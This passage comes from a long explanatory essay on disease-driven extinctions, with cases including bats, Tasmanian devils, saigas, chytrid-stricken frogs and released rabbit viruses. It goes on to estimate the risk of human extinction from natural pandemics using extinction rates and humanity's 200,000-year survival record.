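The trade-off can also disappear. If a pathogen lives mainly in a reservoir, killing a rare second host has almost no effect on its spread, so its evolution depends on what happens in the reservoir. A pathogen that spreads from carcasses or survives in the environment loses little when a host dies. And if animals usually pass on a pathogen long before it kills them, killing fewer of them barely helps it spread.

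Natural selection can favor a strain over milder ones until it eliminates its only host, as long as it infects more animals in the meantime. Biologists call this outcome evolutionary suicide. Density-dependent models rarely produce it, but they can when the host is subject to a strong Allee effect.

Hosts evolve too, if some of them carry useful genetic differences and live long enough to breed. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome seems to have lived with European bats for thousands of years, according to a 2024 review by McCallum and colleagues. But we can't tell from the surviving bat species how often adaptation fails, because any European species that failed to adapt would no longer be there to study.

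### Bats that share their caves with a fungus

White-nose syndrome should be able to cause extinction, because the fungus persists in the caves where bats hibernate and infects several species. Biologists first detected it in North America in 2006, in New York State. *The scope and severity of white-nose syndrome on hibernating bats* (Cheng, Reichard and colleagues, 2021) combined winter counts from more than 200 sites in 27 US states and two Canadian provinces. At infected sites, little brown bats, northern myotis and tricolored bats each declined by more than 90%, while Indiana bats and big brown bats declined by smaller percentages.

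Those figures are for infected sites only, and the disease had not reached every site. The team estimated that it had reached 36% of the little brown bat's range and 79% of the northern myotis's. If the bats had been evenly spread, a 90% loss across those areas would have removed about a third of all little brown bats and 71% of northern myotis. Bats are not evenly spread, so these results are rough, but they show how different a local collapse can be from the loss of a species.

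The area has since grown. KPAX's *White-nose syndrome, a deadly fungal disease, confirmed in bats* (2026) reported the first confirmed case in Montana's Glacier National Park in October.

The northern myotis has probably come closest to disappearing. Hoff, Hoyt and colleagues (2025) report in *The importance of peripheral populations in the face of novel environmental change* that it continues to vanish from caves and mines within three years of the fungus's arrival. They compared these mainland populations with those that persist on Long Island, Martha's Vineyard and Nantucket, off the north-eastern coast of the United States.

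The island bats do encounter the fungus, but fewer carry it and their infections are lighter. On Nantucket, only two of 79 samples tested positive. Hoff and colleagues suggest that the bats hibernate for a shorter time there, which gives the fungus less time to grow. The fungus harms bats during hibernation, and those that survive until spring clear the infection. The islands may therefore act as refuges even though the disease has reached them.

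Nobody had counted the islands' winter colonies before the disease arrived, so Hoff and colleagues compared how often they caught bats in nets in different years. These catch rates can show that bats persist, but they are weaker evidence of how many the islands have lost.

Differences between places also seem to matter on the mainland. *Differential Population Responses to White‐Nose Syndrome Between Two Michigan Bat Hibernacula* (2025) reports that two colonies fared differently for reasons other than the bats' susceptibility. In their review, McCallum and colleagues point to a mix of cave temperature, humidity and species traits.

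There is less evidence that resistance has rescued the Indiana bat. *Low‐Coverage Whole‐Genome Analysis of Population Structure, Bottlenecks, and Selection in Indiana Bats* (2025) compared bats from four states before and after the disease arrived. It found little sign that the same genes had changed in all four states, and many colonies were still shrinking. Bats in different places could have adapted through different genes, which would be harder to detect.

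The news is better in parts of eastern Canada. The Weather Network (2026), in *N.B. devastated bat world offers cause for a bit of optimism*, reports small signs of recovery in New Brunswick, and *Nova Scotia's endangered bats slowly rebounding after population decline* (Hollingsworth, 2026) describes a slow increase in Nova Scotia.

The fungus has not yet driven any bat species extinct, probably because conditions vary across the bats' ranges and the disease is much less deadly in some places than others. The northern myotis would be in far greater danger if it lived only in the mainland caves where it has collapsed. Scarcity probably does not protect the bats, because a nearly empty cave can still infect those that return to it.

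### The contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils

Tasmanian devils provide a different test, because their disease has no known reservoir. Devil facial tumour disease, first reported in north-eastern Tasmania in 1996, is a cancer that devils pass on mainly by biting each other while mating or feeding. Devils usually die within six months of tumours becoming visible.

*Transmission dynamics of Tasmanian devil facial tumor disease* (McCallum, Jones and colleagues, 2009) examined whether the disease could eliminate the species. The researchers trapped, marked and released devils at six sites. If transmission depended on density, infections should have become less common as devils disappeared. But at one site where the population had fallen by up to 90%, more than half of the two- to three-year-olds still had tumours.

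The team then ran the same model with each kind of transmission. With density-dependent spread, devil numbers settled at about 40% of their original level. With frequency-dependent spread, infection stayed common while the population fell towards zero, which matched the field data much better. Frequency-dependent spread also made biological sense, because devils keep seeking mates, and biting them, when few are left.

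The model's estimate of R₀ was uncertain because nobody knew how long an infected devil took to become infectious. Depending on the time between one infection and the next, the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 at one site and from 1.8 to 9.6 at another. The model assumed that devils would remain as vulnerable to the disease as before. Females had begun to breed younger, but the team did not expect this to change the outcome much.

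An earlier forecast, from 2007, put extinction in the wild between 2032 and 2037. Those dates have not arrived, but the outlook has improved. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) describes devils persisting even though the cancer is almost always fatal and has spread through most of their range. A second contagious cancer, which arose independently in a male devil, now threatens them as well.

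One likely reason is evolution. McCallum and colleagues reported in a 2024 review that devils can mount an immune response to the tumour cells, and that genes linked to resistance have changed rapidly. Biologists once thought that devils had too little genetic diversity to recognise these cells as foreign.

Another possibility is that transmission falls after all once devils become very rare. *Disruption of Metapopulation Structure Reduces Tasmanian Devil Facial Tumour Disease Spread* (2021) cites evidence for both kinds of transmission and suggests that they may operate together. Its model assumed density-dependent spread, and infections declined as devils did, contrary to what field workers had seen, so a mixture might fit better. The two explanations are hard to separate because devil populations were becoming sparser while the survivors were evolving.

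As a fallback, McCallum, Jones and colleagues recommended keeping a disease-free "insurance population". If every infected population had died out, the species would have survived in this group and been extinct only in the wild.

### The saiga die-off of 2015

In 2015, an outbreak in Kazakhstan killed about 60% of the world's saigas. The animals already carried the bacterium that caused it, so the disease did not have to spread from herd to herd like a new infection. Hot, humid weather seems to have made the bacterium deadly in many of them at once.

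The threshold α/β offers little protection against this kind of event, because a scattered population that already carries the bacterium could suffer as badly as a crowded one. Almost every animal in the affected herds died, and the species survived because herds elsewhere were unaffected.

Two years later, a livestock virus called peste des petits ruminants spread to saigas in Mongolia and killed 80% of the local population, according to Carlson and colleagues. Livestock can be a reservoir for such a virus, but the Mongolian saigas live far from the main saiga herds in Kazakhstan.

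Saigas recover quickly when people protect them from poaching, because females breed young and often have twins. Kazakhstan had more than a million by 2022, and in 2023 the IUCN moved the species from Critically Endangered to Near Threatened on its Red List. If all the saigas had been in one calving area in 2015, none might have survived to breed.

### Conditions for extinction

For a disease to end a species without much help from other threats, all of these conditions generally have to hold:

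- **Reach.** The pathogen gets to every population, including isolated and captive ones.
- **Lethality.** Almost every infected host dies or stops breeding, and too few are resistant or immune to rebuild the population.
- **No safe places.** Climate, behaviour or local conditions do not make the disease survivable in any part of the range.
- **Speed.** Deaths outpace births, and the hosts die out before they evolve resistance or a milder strain takes over.

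The disease also needs at least one way to finish off the last hosts:

- **Steady contact.** Hosts keep infecting each other at the same rate when few are left.
- **A reservoir.** Another species or life stage carries the pathogen and keeps passing it on.
- **Survival outside the host.** The pathogen lasts in soil, water, caves or carcasses until a new host arrives.
- **A shared trigger.** All the hosts already carry the pathogen, and the same change in conditions makes it deadly everywhere.
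- **Too few survivors.** The population starts so small, or crashes so far, that chance or a failure to breed removes the rest.

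## What "natural origin" means for these pathogens

A disease cannot end a species unless it reaches every population, and in most of the best-documented extinctions people carried it at least part of the way. Biologists still call the pathogens natural, and in one sense they are right. But the word can answer three separate questions:

- Did the pathogen evolve without anyone deliberately modifying it?
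- Did it reach its victims without human help?
- Was a laboratory, zoo or other managed colony involved?

| Case | Evolved without deliberate modification? | Arrived without human help? | Laboratory or managed colony involved? | Outcome for the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs worldwide, Bd | Yes | No, though it also spread locally by itself | Possibly, through exported laboratory frogs | Up to 90 presumed extinct, at least in the wild |
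| Sharp-snouted day frog, Bd | Yes | Probably not | Only for the last captive frogs | Extinct |
| Hawaiian birds, malaria and pox | Yes | No; ships brought the mosquito | No | Several extinct |
| Christmas Island rats, probably a trypanosome | Yes | No; it probably came with a ship's rats | No | Both extinct |
| *Partula turgida*, microsporidian | Yes | Unknown | Yes, a zoo colony | Extinct |
| Eelgrass limpet, disease of its food plant | Yes | Unknown | No | Extinct |
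| Kihansi spray toad, Bd | Yes | Probably not | None known | Extinct in the wild |
| North American bats, white-nose syndrome | Yes | Probably not; the fungus seems to have come from Europe | No | Severe local losses |
| Tasmanian devil, contagious cancer | Yes | Yes; it arose in a devil | No | Survives |
| Saiga, bacterial outbreak of 2015 | Yes | Yes; the animals already carried it | No | Recovered |
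| Mallorcan midwife toad, Bd | Yes | No | Yes, a breeding programme | Survives |
| European rabbit in France, myxoma virus | Yes | No | Yes, laboratory stock | Survives |
| European rabbit in Australia, haemorrhagic disease virus | Yes | No | Yes, a field trial | Survives |

Every pathogen in the table evolved without deliberate modification, though people can influence evolution by accident. O'Hanlon and colleagues identified three hybrid strains of Bd, including two from South Africa that combined the panzootic lineage with the Cape lineage, which is found mainly in Africa. These hybrids probably exist because people brought separate lineages together.

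The devils and the saigas are the only clear cases in which the pathogen did not need people to transport it, and both species survive. The extinction of the eelgrass limpet may not have involved human transport either. MacPhee and Greenwood mention it as a case of "pathogen pollution", the spread of pathogens by people, but the organism that killed the eelgrass may have been native to the coasts where it struck.

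Pathogens may sometimes drive species extinct without human help, even though few such cases are known. The usual counts of extinctions start in 1500, when ships were beginning to connect the continents. If a disease had wiped out an island bird 10,000 years ago, nobody would have recorded it, and the bird's bones probably wouldn't reveal the cause.

### The trade in clawed frogs

Some biologists have suspected that the medical trade in African clawed frogs, *Xenopus laevis*, spread Bd. The species lays eggs after being injected with a pregnant woman's urine, which contains hormones that trigger ovulation. Researchers turned this into a pregnancy test in the 1930s, and hospitals around the world began ordering live frogs from South Africa. Other tests later replaced the frogs, but by then biologists were using the species to study immunity and embryonic development.

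Weldon, du Preez and colleagues proposed in *Origin of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus* (2004) that these exports had carried Bd out of Africa. The South African hatchery that controlled the trade shipped 3,803 frogs abroad in 1949 and 4,950 in 1970. By 1998 to 2004, the trade had grown to more than 10,000 frogs a year, sent to 132 facilities in 30 countries (Weldon, De Villiers and Du Preez, *Quantification of the trade*, 2007).

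Clawed frogs make good carriers because they seldom fall ill. Researchers in the 2004 study examined skin from 697 preserved clawed frogs of three species and found Bd in 19, or 2.7%. The earliest infected frog dated from 1938 and was the oldest known case anywhere when the study was published. The proportion infected did not change significantly over the following decades, as one would expect if the fungus had long been established in southern Africa.

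Later discoveries have weakened the argument from dates. Besides the 1888 record from the United States, *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians* lists one from Brazil in 1894, and both are decades older than the export of frogs for pregnancy tests. Infection in Africa may also be older than the first record of it there. Only 19 of the 697 frogs dated from before 1931, and if 2.7% of frogs were infected then too, the chance of finding no infected frogs among those 19 is about 59%.

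The genetic evidence for an Asian origin is a larger problem. The museum studies of clawed frogs also don't show which lineage the animals carried. Vredenburg, Felt and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Xenopus*, found Bd in three of 23 clawed frogs captured in the wild in California, where the species is not native. They could not identify the strain, so the frogs may have brought the fungus with them or caught it after they arrived.

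The timing is consistent with a link but doesn't establish one. Frog exports from Africa peaked in the 1950s, about 30 years before the peak in frog declines. Escaped frogs may have needed those decades to establish wild populations and infect other species, but other trades were also growing during that time. *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program* singles out the bullfrog trade.

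Tinsley, Coxhead and colleagues (2015), in *Chytrid fungus infections in laboratory and introduced Xenopus laevis populations*, tested whether clawed frogs in Britain had passed the chytrid fungus Bd to native species. They first checked laboratory colonies and found the fungus in 24 of 27, but in only about 7% of the 1,795 frogs tested. Infection was much more common in the cold, with Bd in all 22 frogs kept at 10 °C but only one of 35 siblings kept at 20 °C.

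Clawed frogs had also lived wild in Wales for about 50 years, in ponds that stay below 10 °C for more than half the year. In April 2008, 84% of those tested at one pond carried Bd. If the fungus passed easily to native amphibians, it should have done so there. Yet tests found it in only one of 174 native frogs, toads and newts from Wales and Lincolnshire, the other area where clawed frogs lived wild. That one was a young toad about two kilometres from the infected pond, and someone had probably moved it there.

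None of the 55 native animals from places with infected clawed frogs tested positive for Bd. A sample this small could still miss an infection rate of up to about 5%, and any animals that had died quickly would not have been sampled. But native amphibians remained abundant at these sites. Tinsley and colleagues knew of no record from any country of introduced clawed frogs passing Bd to native species living alongside them.

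Clawed frogs certainly carried Bd into laboratories and may have carried it into the wild in some countries. Britain's native species might be less vulnerable than the stream frogs of Queensland or Central America. But the evidence that the laboratory trade started the worldwide frog declines is weak. O'Hanlon and colleagues write that the panzootic lineage spread by a "yet unknown route".

### The toads of Mallorca

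There is much better evidence that a breeding programme carried Bd to wild toads on the Spanish island of Mallorca. Biologists knew the Mallorcan midwife toad only from fossils until 1978, when they found living toads in remote mountain gorges. Conservationists bred the species in captivity and released some to establish new populations.

In *Invasive pathogens threaten species recovery programs* (2008), Walker, Bosch and colleagues traced the infection after someone found a dead young toad on the island in 2004. They reported that in 1991 the breeding facility had put *Xenopus gilli*, an endangered South African frog related to the laboratory species, in the same room as the midwife toads. After it arrived, 23 of the captive toads died. The facility had kept the bodies of five toads that died that year, and three carried Bd, as did one of the two *X. gilli* bodies the team examined.

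The team found Bd in four of 21 wild toad populations in Mallorca. All or nearly all of the tadpoles sampled were infected in two of them, one of which had received toads from the facility in 1991. Five samples of the fungus from the island were genetically identical to each other and different from known strains in mainland Spain and Britain, as one would expect after a single introduction.

The infected bodies came from toads that died in captivity, so researchers can only infer that the released toads were infected. Walker and colleagues could not identify the strain's original home because they had too few samples from other countries. *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage* has since added support for a southern African source. It reports that the fungus that infected the Kihansi spray toad in Tanzania is closely related to strains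 from both Mallorca and river frogs in the Drakensberg mountains of southern Africa.

The Mallorcan species survived the outbreak. Imperial College London's *Captive breeding introduced infectious disease to Mallorcan amphibians* reported in 2008 that toads were doing well in three of the four infected populations. More than half of the island's populations came from reintroductions, so the programme probably helped the species far more than it harmed it. The researchers later removed tadpoles from infected ponds and disinfected the water. Science News' *Ponds and their toads cured of dreaded disease* reported that four of the five ponds treated in 2013 had stayed free of Bd.

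The Kihansi spray toad has done much worse. It lived only in the spray of waterfalls in one gorge and was extinct in the wild by 2009, although a dam had also cut off most of the water that produced the spray. *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus (Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis)* reports that 98% of the 1,000 captive-bred toads released in the gorge in February 2022 died. That December, 32% of skin samples from amphibians there tested positive for Bd. It isn't clear how the fungus first reached the gorge. The species survives only because of captive colonies, and such colonies carry a risk of spreading disease.

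### Two viruses released on rabbits

The rabbit outbreaks come closer to what people usually mean by laboratory risk, because researchers already had both viruses and knew they were deadly. Myxoma virus evolved in wild rabbits in the Americas, where it usually causes only a mild skin tumour. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which at first killed more than 99% of those infected. Australia released the virus in 1950 to control the rabbits that settlers had introduced.

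Two years later a retired French physician, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, wanted to get rid of the rabbits on his walled estate west of Paris. He obtained the virus from a laboratory in Switzerland and, in June 1952, injected two rabbits with it. The disease soon spread beyond the estate and within a few years had killed an estimated 90% of France's wild rabbits. It reached Britain in 1953 and killed well over 90% of the rabbits there.

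The European rabbit survived partly because both it and the virus evolved. Milder strains became common because they gave mosquitoes and fleas more time to pick up the virus, and the surviving rabbits passed on genes for resistance.

Myxomatosis contributed to the loss of another species from Britain, the large blue butterfly. Its caterpillars depend on an ant that needs warm, closely grazed grassland. When the rabbits died, the grass grew taller, the ground became cooler and the ants declined. The butterfly disappeared from Britain in 1979 but survived in other countries, and conservationists later reintroduced it from Sweden.

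Scientists first noticed rabbit haemorrhagic disease in 1984, when it killed large numbers of farmed rabbits in China. Australian researchers imported the virus to test it as another means of rabbit control, and in 1995 they began a trial in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. The virus escaped the pens around the end of September and had reached the mainland by October, probably carried by flies. Officials tried to contain it, but within weeks it was killing rabbits hundreds of kilometres away.

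In some dry regions, rabbit numbers fell by as much as 95%. Losses were smaller in cooler, wetter places, where many rabbits had some immunity from a harmless related virus. The government began releasing the virus across the country in 1996. The following year, New Zealand's government refused to allow its import, but farmers smuggled it in and spread it.

The Australian escape was a laboratory-related outbreak because it began with a trial. The French outbreak is harder to classify, since a laboratory supplied the virus but a landowner released it on purpose. Neither virus was engineered, and neither has driven a species extinct. But the IUCN now lists the European rabbit as Endangered because of losses in its native range in Spain, Portugal and south-western France. Myxomatosis contributed to the decline there, as did strains of the haemorrhagic disease virus that spread within Europe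 and did not come from the Australian trial.

The rabbits are also an unusual test of how hard it is to eliminate a species with disease, because Australians used both viruses to kill as many rabbits as possible. European rabbits breed quickly, so they can survive heavy losses better than most mammals.

### What these extinctions measure

The pathogens in these cases all evolved naturally, a point often made by people who use extinctions as a warning about nature. But calling the pathogens natural gives the wrong impression of how they arrived. Most of the cases show the danger of moving a pathogen to hosts that have never been exposed to it. Hawaii, for example, had no mosquitoes to spread malaria until people brought them. Such introductions can happen without people, but ships and aircraft have made them far more common.

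These extinctions are also poor evidence about laboratories. Nobody was doing research on the pathogens that reached Hawaii or Christmas Island. A zoo that keeps a snail, a programme that breeds toads and a team that tests a lethal virus are all managed institutions, but they pose different dangers, and only the virus team deliberately worked with a pathogen. The toad programme released its animals seven years before anyone had described Bd.

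One could reply that pathogens spread by human transport should still count as natural risks. Historians treat the Black Death as a natural pandemic even though ships carried the plague. HIV came from a chimpanzee virus and spread around the world through ordinary human contact and travel. If a new animal virus infected a farmer and reached other continents by air, most people would call that a natural pandemic. By the same standard, bird malaria in Hawaii would count as natural too.

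This reply is right about the comparison with laboratories. Someone who divides all pandemics into natural and laboratory-related ones should count the outbreaks spread by ship's rats and traded frogs as natural, because research did not start them. Leaving them out would understate the natural risk.

But the animal cases only partly resemble human pandemics. Isolation protected frogs in Queensland from a fungus on another continent until people brought it in. Humans carry infections with them when they travel, and few groups are still isolated, so a pathogen that is new to us will usually come from another species. Bd, bird malaria and the rat trypanosome also came from other species, but these were fairly close relatives of their victims, so the pathogens were already suited to similar bodies. Most animals that people farm, hunt or trade are much more distantly related to us.

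Counting transport as natural also means that natural risk can change quickly. Toby Ord's argument relies on humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival, but for almost all of that time nobody could cross an ocean in a day or keep thousands of animals in one building. That survival is weaker evidence about a risk that grows with travel and trade.

People can also reduce this kind of risk without changing how pathogens evolve. Walker and colleagues recommended strict screening, quarantine and separate facilities for each species before any release. Screening for Bd could not have protected Mallorca in 1991, because nobody knew the fungus existed, but keeping the South African frogs in another building might have.

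## What the animal record and human survival say about natural pandemics

No natural disease has driven humans extinct, so researchers have had to estimate the risk indirectly. One method is to take the rate at which disease has driven other species extinct and judge how far it applies to humans. Another is to use the fact that humans have survived for at least 200,000 years to set an upper limit on the yearly risk in the past. Both methods give low estimates, but crowding and travel have weakened the assumptions behind them.

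### From a count to a rate

The count of 31 disease-related extinctions comes from the 2004 Red List, which covered about 38,000 species. Over 500 years, that many species add up to 19 million species-years. At that rate, a species has about a 1.6-in-a-million chance each year of going extinct with disease among the causes.

Using 500 years assumes that people would have noticed such extinctions at any time since 1500. If they could have done so only in the last 150 years, the same 31 cases fall within 5.7 million species-years, and the rate rises to 5.4 per million species-years. Counting all 172,620 species that assessors had evaluated by 2025 would instead lower the 500-year rate to 0.36 per million, if disease had caused no extinctions among the added species.

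The choice of cases matters even more. The last column below shows the chance per century for a species that faced each rate.

| Cases | Species | Years | Rate per million species-years | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 38,000 | 500 | 1.6 | 1 in 6,100 |
| All 31 | 38,000 | 150 | 5.4 | 1 in 1,800 |
| The three with laboratory evidence | 38,000 | 500 | 0.16 | 1 in 63,000 |
| The two Christmas Island rats, among mammals only | About 6,000 | 500 | 0.7 | 1 in 15,000 |
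| The 90 amphibians presumed lost to chytrid fungi | About 7,700 | 50 | 230 | 1 in 43 |

The highest rate is nearly 1,500 times the lowest. The amphibian rate is so high because one fungus, Bd, reached many vulnerable species within a few decades, and nobody knows whether the next 50 years will bring another like it.

Fossils provide a comparison from before people began moving pathogens around. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects published extinction rates for mammals. The highest is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years from all causes, and another estimate is 0.4. Since 1500, disease alone has ended species at a rate of 1.6, almost as high as the highest rate that fossils suggest for all causes combined. All 833 extinctions in the 2006 count give a rate of about 44, some 24 times that fossil rate. The disease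 rate is probably far too high for the deeper past, because it comes from an unusual period in which ships carried mosquitoes and rats to islands that had never had them.

### Why the rate does not carry over to people

Most of the 31 species had small ranges, and all of them faced other threats besides disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that humans have a wide range, a large population and a varied diet, all of which protect a species. Humans also have long generations and large bodies, which sometimes make a species more vulnerable. Unlike other animals, people can identify a pathogen, isolate the sick and make vaccines. But an infected person can also reach another continent within a day.

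A better approach is to take the conditions under which disease can end a species and ask whether humans meet them.

To drive humans extinct, a pathogen would first have to reach everyone. In *When to Worry*, the physician Amesh Adalja remarks that the Christmas Island rat couldn't escape its island. People can't leave the planet either, but they can close ports to keep a disease out of some places. In 1918 American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population.

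Next, the pathogen would have to kill nearly everyone it infected. If a disease infected all eight billion people and killed 99.9% of them, eight million would survive. Even a fatality rate of 99.9999% would leave 8,000. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but people hardly ever pass it on. The influenza of 1918 spread around the world and killed 1% to 5% of all people, by estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. They add that a disease could also drive humans extinct by making nearly everyone infertile, which would give people less reason to hide from it at first.

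Almost any fast-moving lethal disease would kill people faster than births could replace them. A rabbit population can replace heavy losses within a few years, but the human population grew by only a little over 2% a year even at its fastest, in the 1960s.

The last few million people would be the hardest for a pandemic to kill. People who know that a disease is spreading avoid one another, so transmission falls as fear rises, even where the population is still dense. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, an essay on biosecurity strategy, argues that extinction might require a pathogen that people catch from their surroundings, because otherwise some could survive by keeping apart. This fits the animal cases, in which infected water or a reservoir host that tolerated the infection kept exposing the survivors.

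Bats, rodents, birds and livestock are reservoirs of infections that can spread to humans. But a reservoir can eliminate a species only if it keeps exposing almost every member to infection. In lowland Hawaii, mosquitoes could bite any honeycreeper that stayed there. Plague persists in wild rodents on several continents and still infects people who come near them, but most people never come near these rodents.

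Adalja agrees with most experts that a disease could not cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins are a little more cautious. They know of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause extinction, but they think disease could contribute alongside other disasters. The lack of a known pathway is reassuring but not conclusive. Before 1998, no biologist had described the skin fungus that was killing frogs across several continents, and by then it had already done most of its damage.

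### The epidemics that followed 1492

The collapse of Indigenous populations in the Americas is the nearest human parallel to a new disease reaching a species with no history of exposure. In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues divided the two continents into 119 regions and combined the published population estimates for each. According to Business Insider, they estimated that about 60.5 million people lived there before European contact, and that violence and new pathogens had killed about 55 million of them, or 90%, by 1600.

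The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019) compares the death toll in the Americas with that of the Black Death, which killed about 30% of Europe's people. It attributes the difference partly to Indigenous Americans' some 13,000 years of isolation from Eurasian and African populations, and partly to successive epidemics, as survivors of smallpox caught influenza and then measles. Warfare, famine and colonial atrocities killed many of the rest.

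Nobody counted the population in 1492, so the percentage lost depends on an estimate. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Columbian Exchange* describes how the estimation methods differ. The ethnologist James Mooney assumed that early observers had exaggerated, so he took the lowest figure he could find for each tribe and estimated 1.15 million people north of Mexico. Later scholars have used counts of warriors, baptism and tax records, and the area of land under corn and beans. The loss is large across a wide range of estimates. If only 30 million people had lived in the Americas in 1492 and the same 5.5 million remained in 1600, the loss would still be about 82%.

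The 90% figure compares populations 108 years apart, so it is not a fatality rate for any disease. A fall of that size averages about 2% a year, net of births. Many children were never born because their would-be parents had died, fled or gone hungry. Historians also can't fully separate the deaths by cause, because a family too sick to plant could starve, and people driven from their land were more likely to fall ill.

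Several conditions for extinction were present. The pathogens reached most of two continents, where almost nobody had immunity. The colonists served as a kind of reservoir, because many had survived these diseases in childhood and ships kept bringing new infections from populations large enough to keep the diseases circulating. Some communities disappeared entirely, but millions of people survived under conditions far worse than disease alone would have created.

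That is some evidence that it is hard for epidemics to kill everyone, but it concerns diseases like smallpox, which typically killed about three in ten of the people it infected, so it shows little about a pathogen that kills nearly every host. The parallel also overstates the risk in one respect, because humanity as a whole has no larger population across an ocean that could bring it a whole set of diseases already adapted to people. New human diseases now have to come from other species, and they usually arrive one at a time.

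### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

The second method needs no list of diseases or victims. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that every year carries the same chance, μ, of human extinction from all natural causes combined. The chance of surviving for t years is then:

e^(−μt)

If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, μt over 200,000 years would be 20, and the chance of surviving would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. Humans did survive, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. At a risk of 1 in a million a year, μt would be 0.2 and the chance of surviving would be 82%, so our survival doesn't count against a risk that low.

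A bound comes from choosing how lucky a history one is prepared to accept. If L is the chance of surviving so long, solving the formula for μ gives:

μ = ln(1/L) / t

For L = 0.1, the upper bound is 2.3 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. Any higher risk would have given humans less than a one in ten chance of surviving this long. For L = 0.000001, the bound is 13.8 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the first bound as modestly secure and the second as nearly certain.

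Starting the clock earlier makes both bounds tighter.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly bound, L = 0.1 | Yearly bound, L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older, partly archaic fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

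These are upper bounds on the combined risk from all natural causes, including asteroids, volcanoes and disease. The true risk from disease could be a thousand times lower than these bounds, and the history would look the same. The probability that the true risk is below 1 in 87,000 also depends on what one believed before looking at the survival record, so L = 0.1 does not mean that this probability is 90%.

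The bound for the genus is the most doubtful, because every other species of *Homo* has died out and the two-million-year record covers only the line that led to living people. Fossils of other hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) provide a check. Their median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. A constant extinction risk with a median survival of 620,000 years is about 1 in 890,000 a year, which almost matches the genus bound. The highest fossil extinction rate for mammals as a whole is about 1 in 560,000 a year, which fits the bounds for our own species but slightly exceeds the one for the genus.

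### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Only a species that still exists can calculate how long it has lasted. If developing science always took 200,000 years, every species that did this calculation would find that it had survived for at least 200,000 years, however dangerous its world had been. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

To see how much this could distort the result, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. They modelled its timing in four ways: as a single chance step, as a step that becomes more likely with time, as a series of steps, and as a fixed number of years.

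In the single-step model, the distortion stays small. Even if science were expected to take billions of years, the bound of 1 in 87,000 would loosen only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because the few species that reach science in a very dangerous world must do so early, before they go extinct. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million. The species that reached science would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so a history of 200,000 years would still be evidence of a safer world.

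The distortion becomes serious only if early science is almost impossible. In the extreme case, where science takes exactly 190,000 years, only the remaining 10,000 years count as evidence, and the bound on yearly risk weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300. The model needed a series of 16 steps to make a 200,000-year history unsurprising at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000. With that many steps, the chance of completing them all within the first 100,000 years was less than 0.02%.

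Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such rigid timing implausible. They note that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing varied between groups, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have been dating fossils 100,000 years ago, a possibility the argument depends on.

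Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates from the historical record at all. If so, the original bounds need no correction. Evidence from other mammals is also less exposed to this possible bias, because the extinction of a mammal species ten million years ago had little effect on whether humans would exist to study it. Extinction rates estimated from fossils are low for mammals and hominins too, so luck among human ancestors is unlikely to explain the whole result.

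### What crowding and travel change

The formula assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that disease is a borderline case, because modern travel could spread a natural infection that would once have killed only a local population. They suggest asking how much modern conditions would have to raise the risk. For the risk to reach 1 in 1,000 a year, for example, modern conditions would have to raise it to 14 times the loosest bound or 870 times the tightest.

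They add that if human activity pushed a natural risk to more than twice the bound, most of that risk would come from human activity. This is a fair way to assign causes, but it doesn't make anyone safer. A virus that evolved in a bat and spread by air would be just as deadly whether the risk was classed as natural or human-caused.

David Manheim, a risk researcher, argued in 2018 that earlier work had underestimated the risk of natural pandemics. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) builds on his point that a pathogen that could now cause a global disaster might, for most of human history, have killed one isolated group and left no trace for archaeologists.

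Suppose that once every 2,000 years, an animal virus entered a band of a few hundred people, killed them all and died with them. This would have happened 100 times in 200,000 years without endangering the species, and probably nobody today would know. If such a virus could now reach everybody, the yearly risk of extinction would be 1 in 2,000, more than 40 times the survival record's bound of 1 in 87,000. The record can't rule this out because it bounds only the past risk of human extinction, not how often a sufficiently lethal pathogen appeared.

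Baum concludes that deep history doesn't rule out a high continuing chance of extinction from natural pandemics, which is a weak claim. Nobody has evidence that the imaginary virus ever existed, and one that killed a whole band quickly might die out just as quickly in a town. Ancient groups also traded and married across long distances, so many were less isolated than those in the example. Some other mammals also live in large, connected herds. Rinderpest, a cattle virus that swept through eastern and southern Africa in the 1890s, killed most of the buffalo in many areas, but the species recovered.

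Humans have survived a century of air travel, but that period is so short that it rules out very little by itself. At L = 0.1, the same formula gives an upper bound on extinction risk of 2.3% a year. A stronger conclusion has to draw on how diseases behave.

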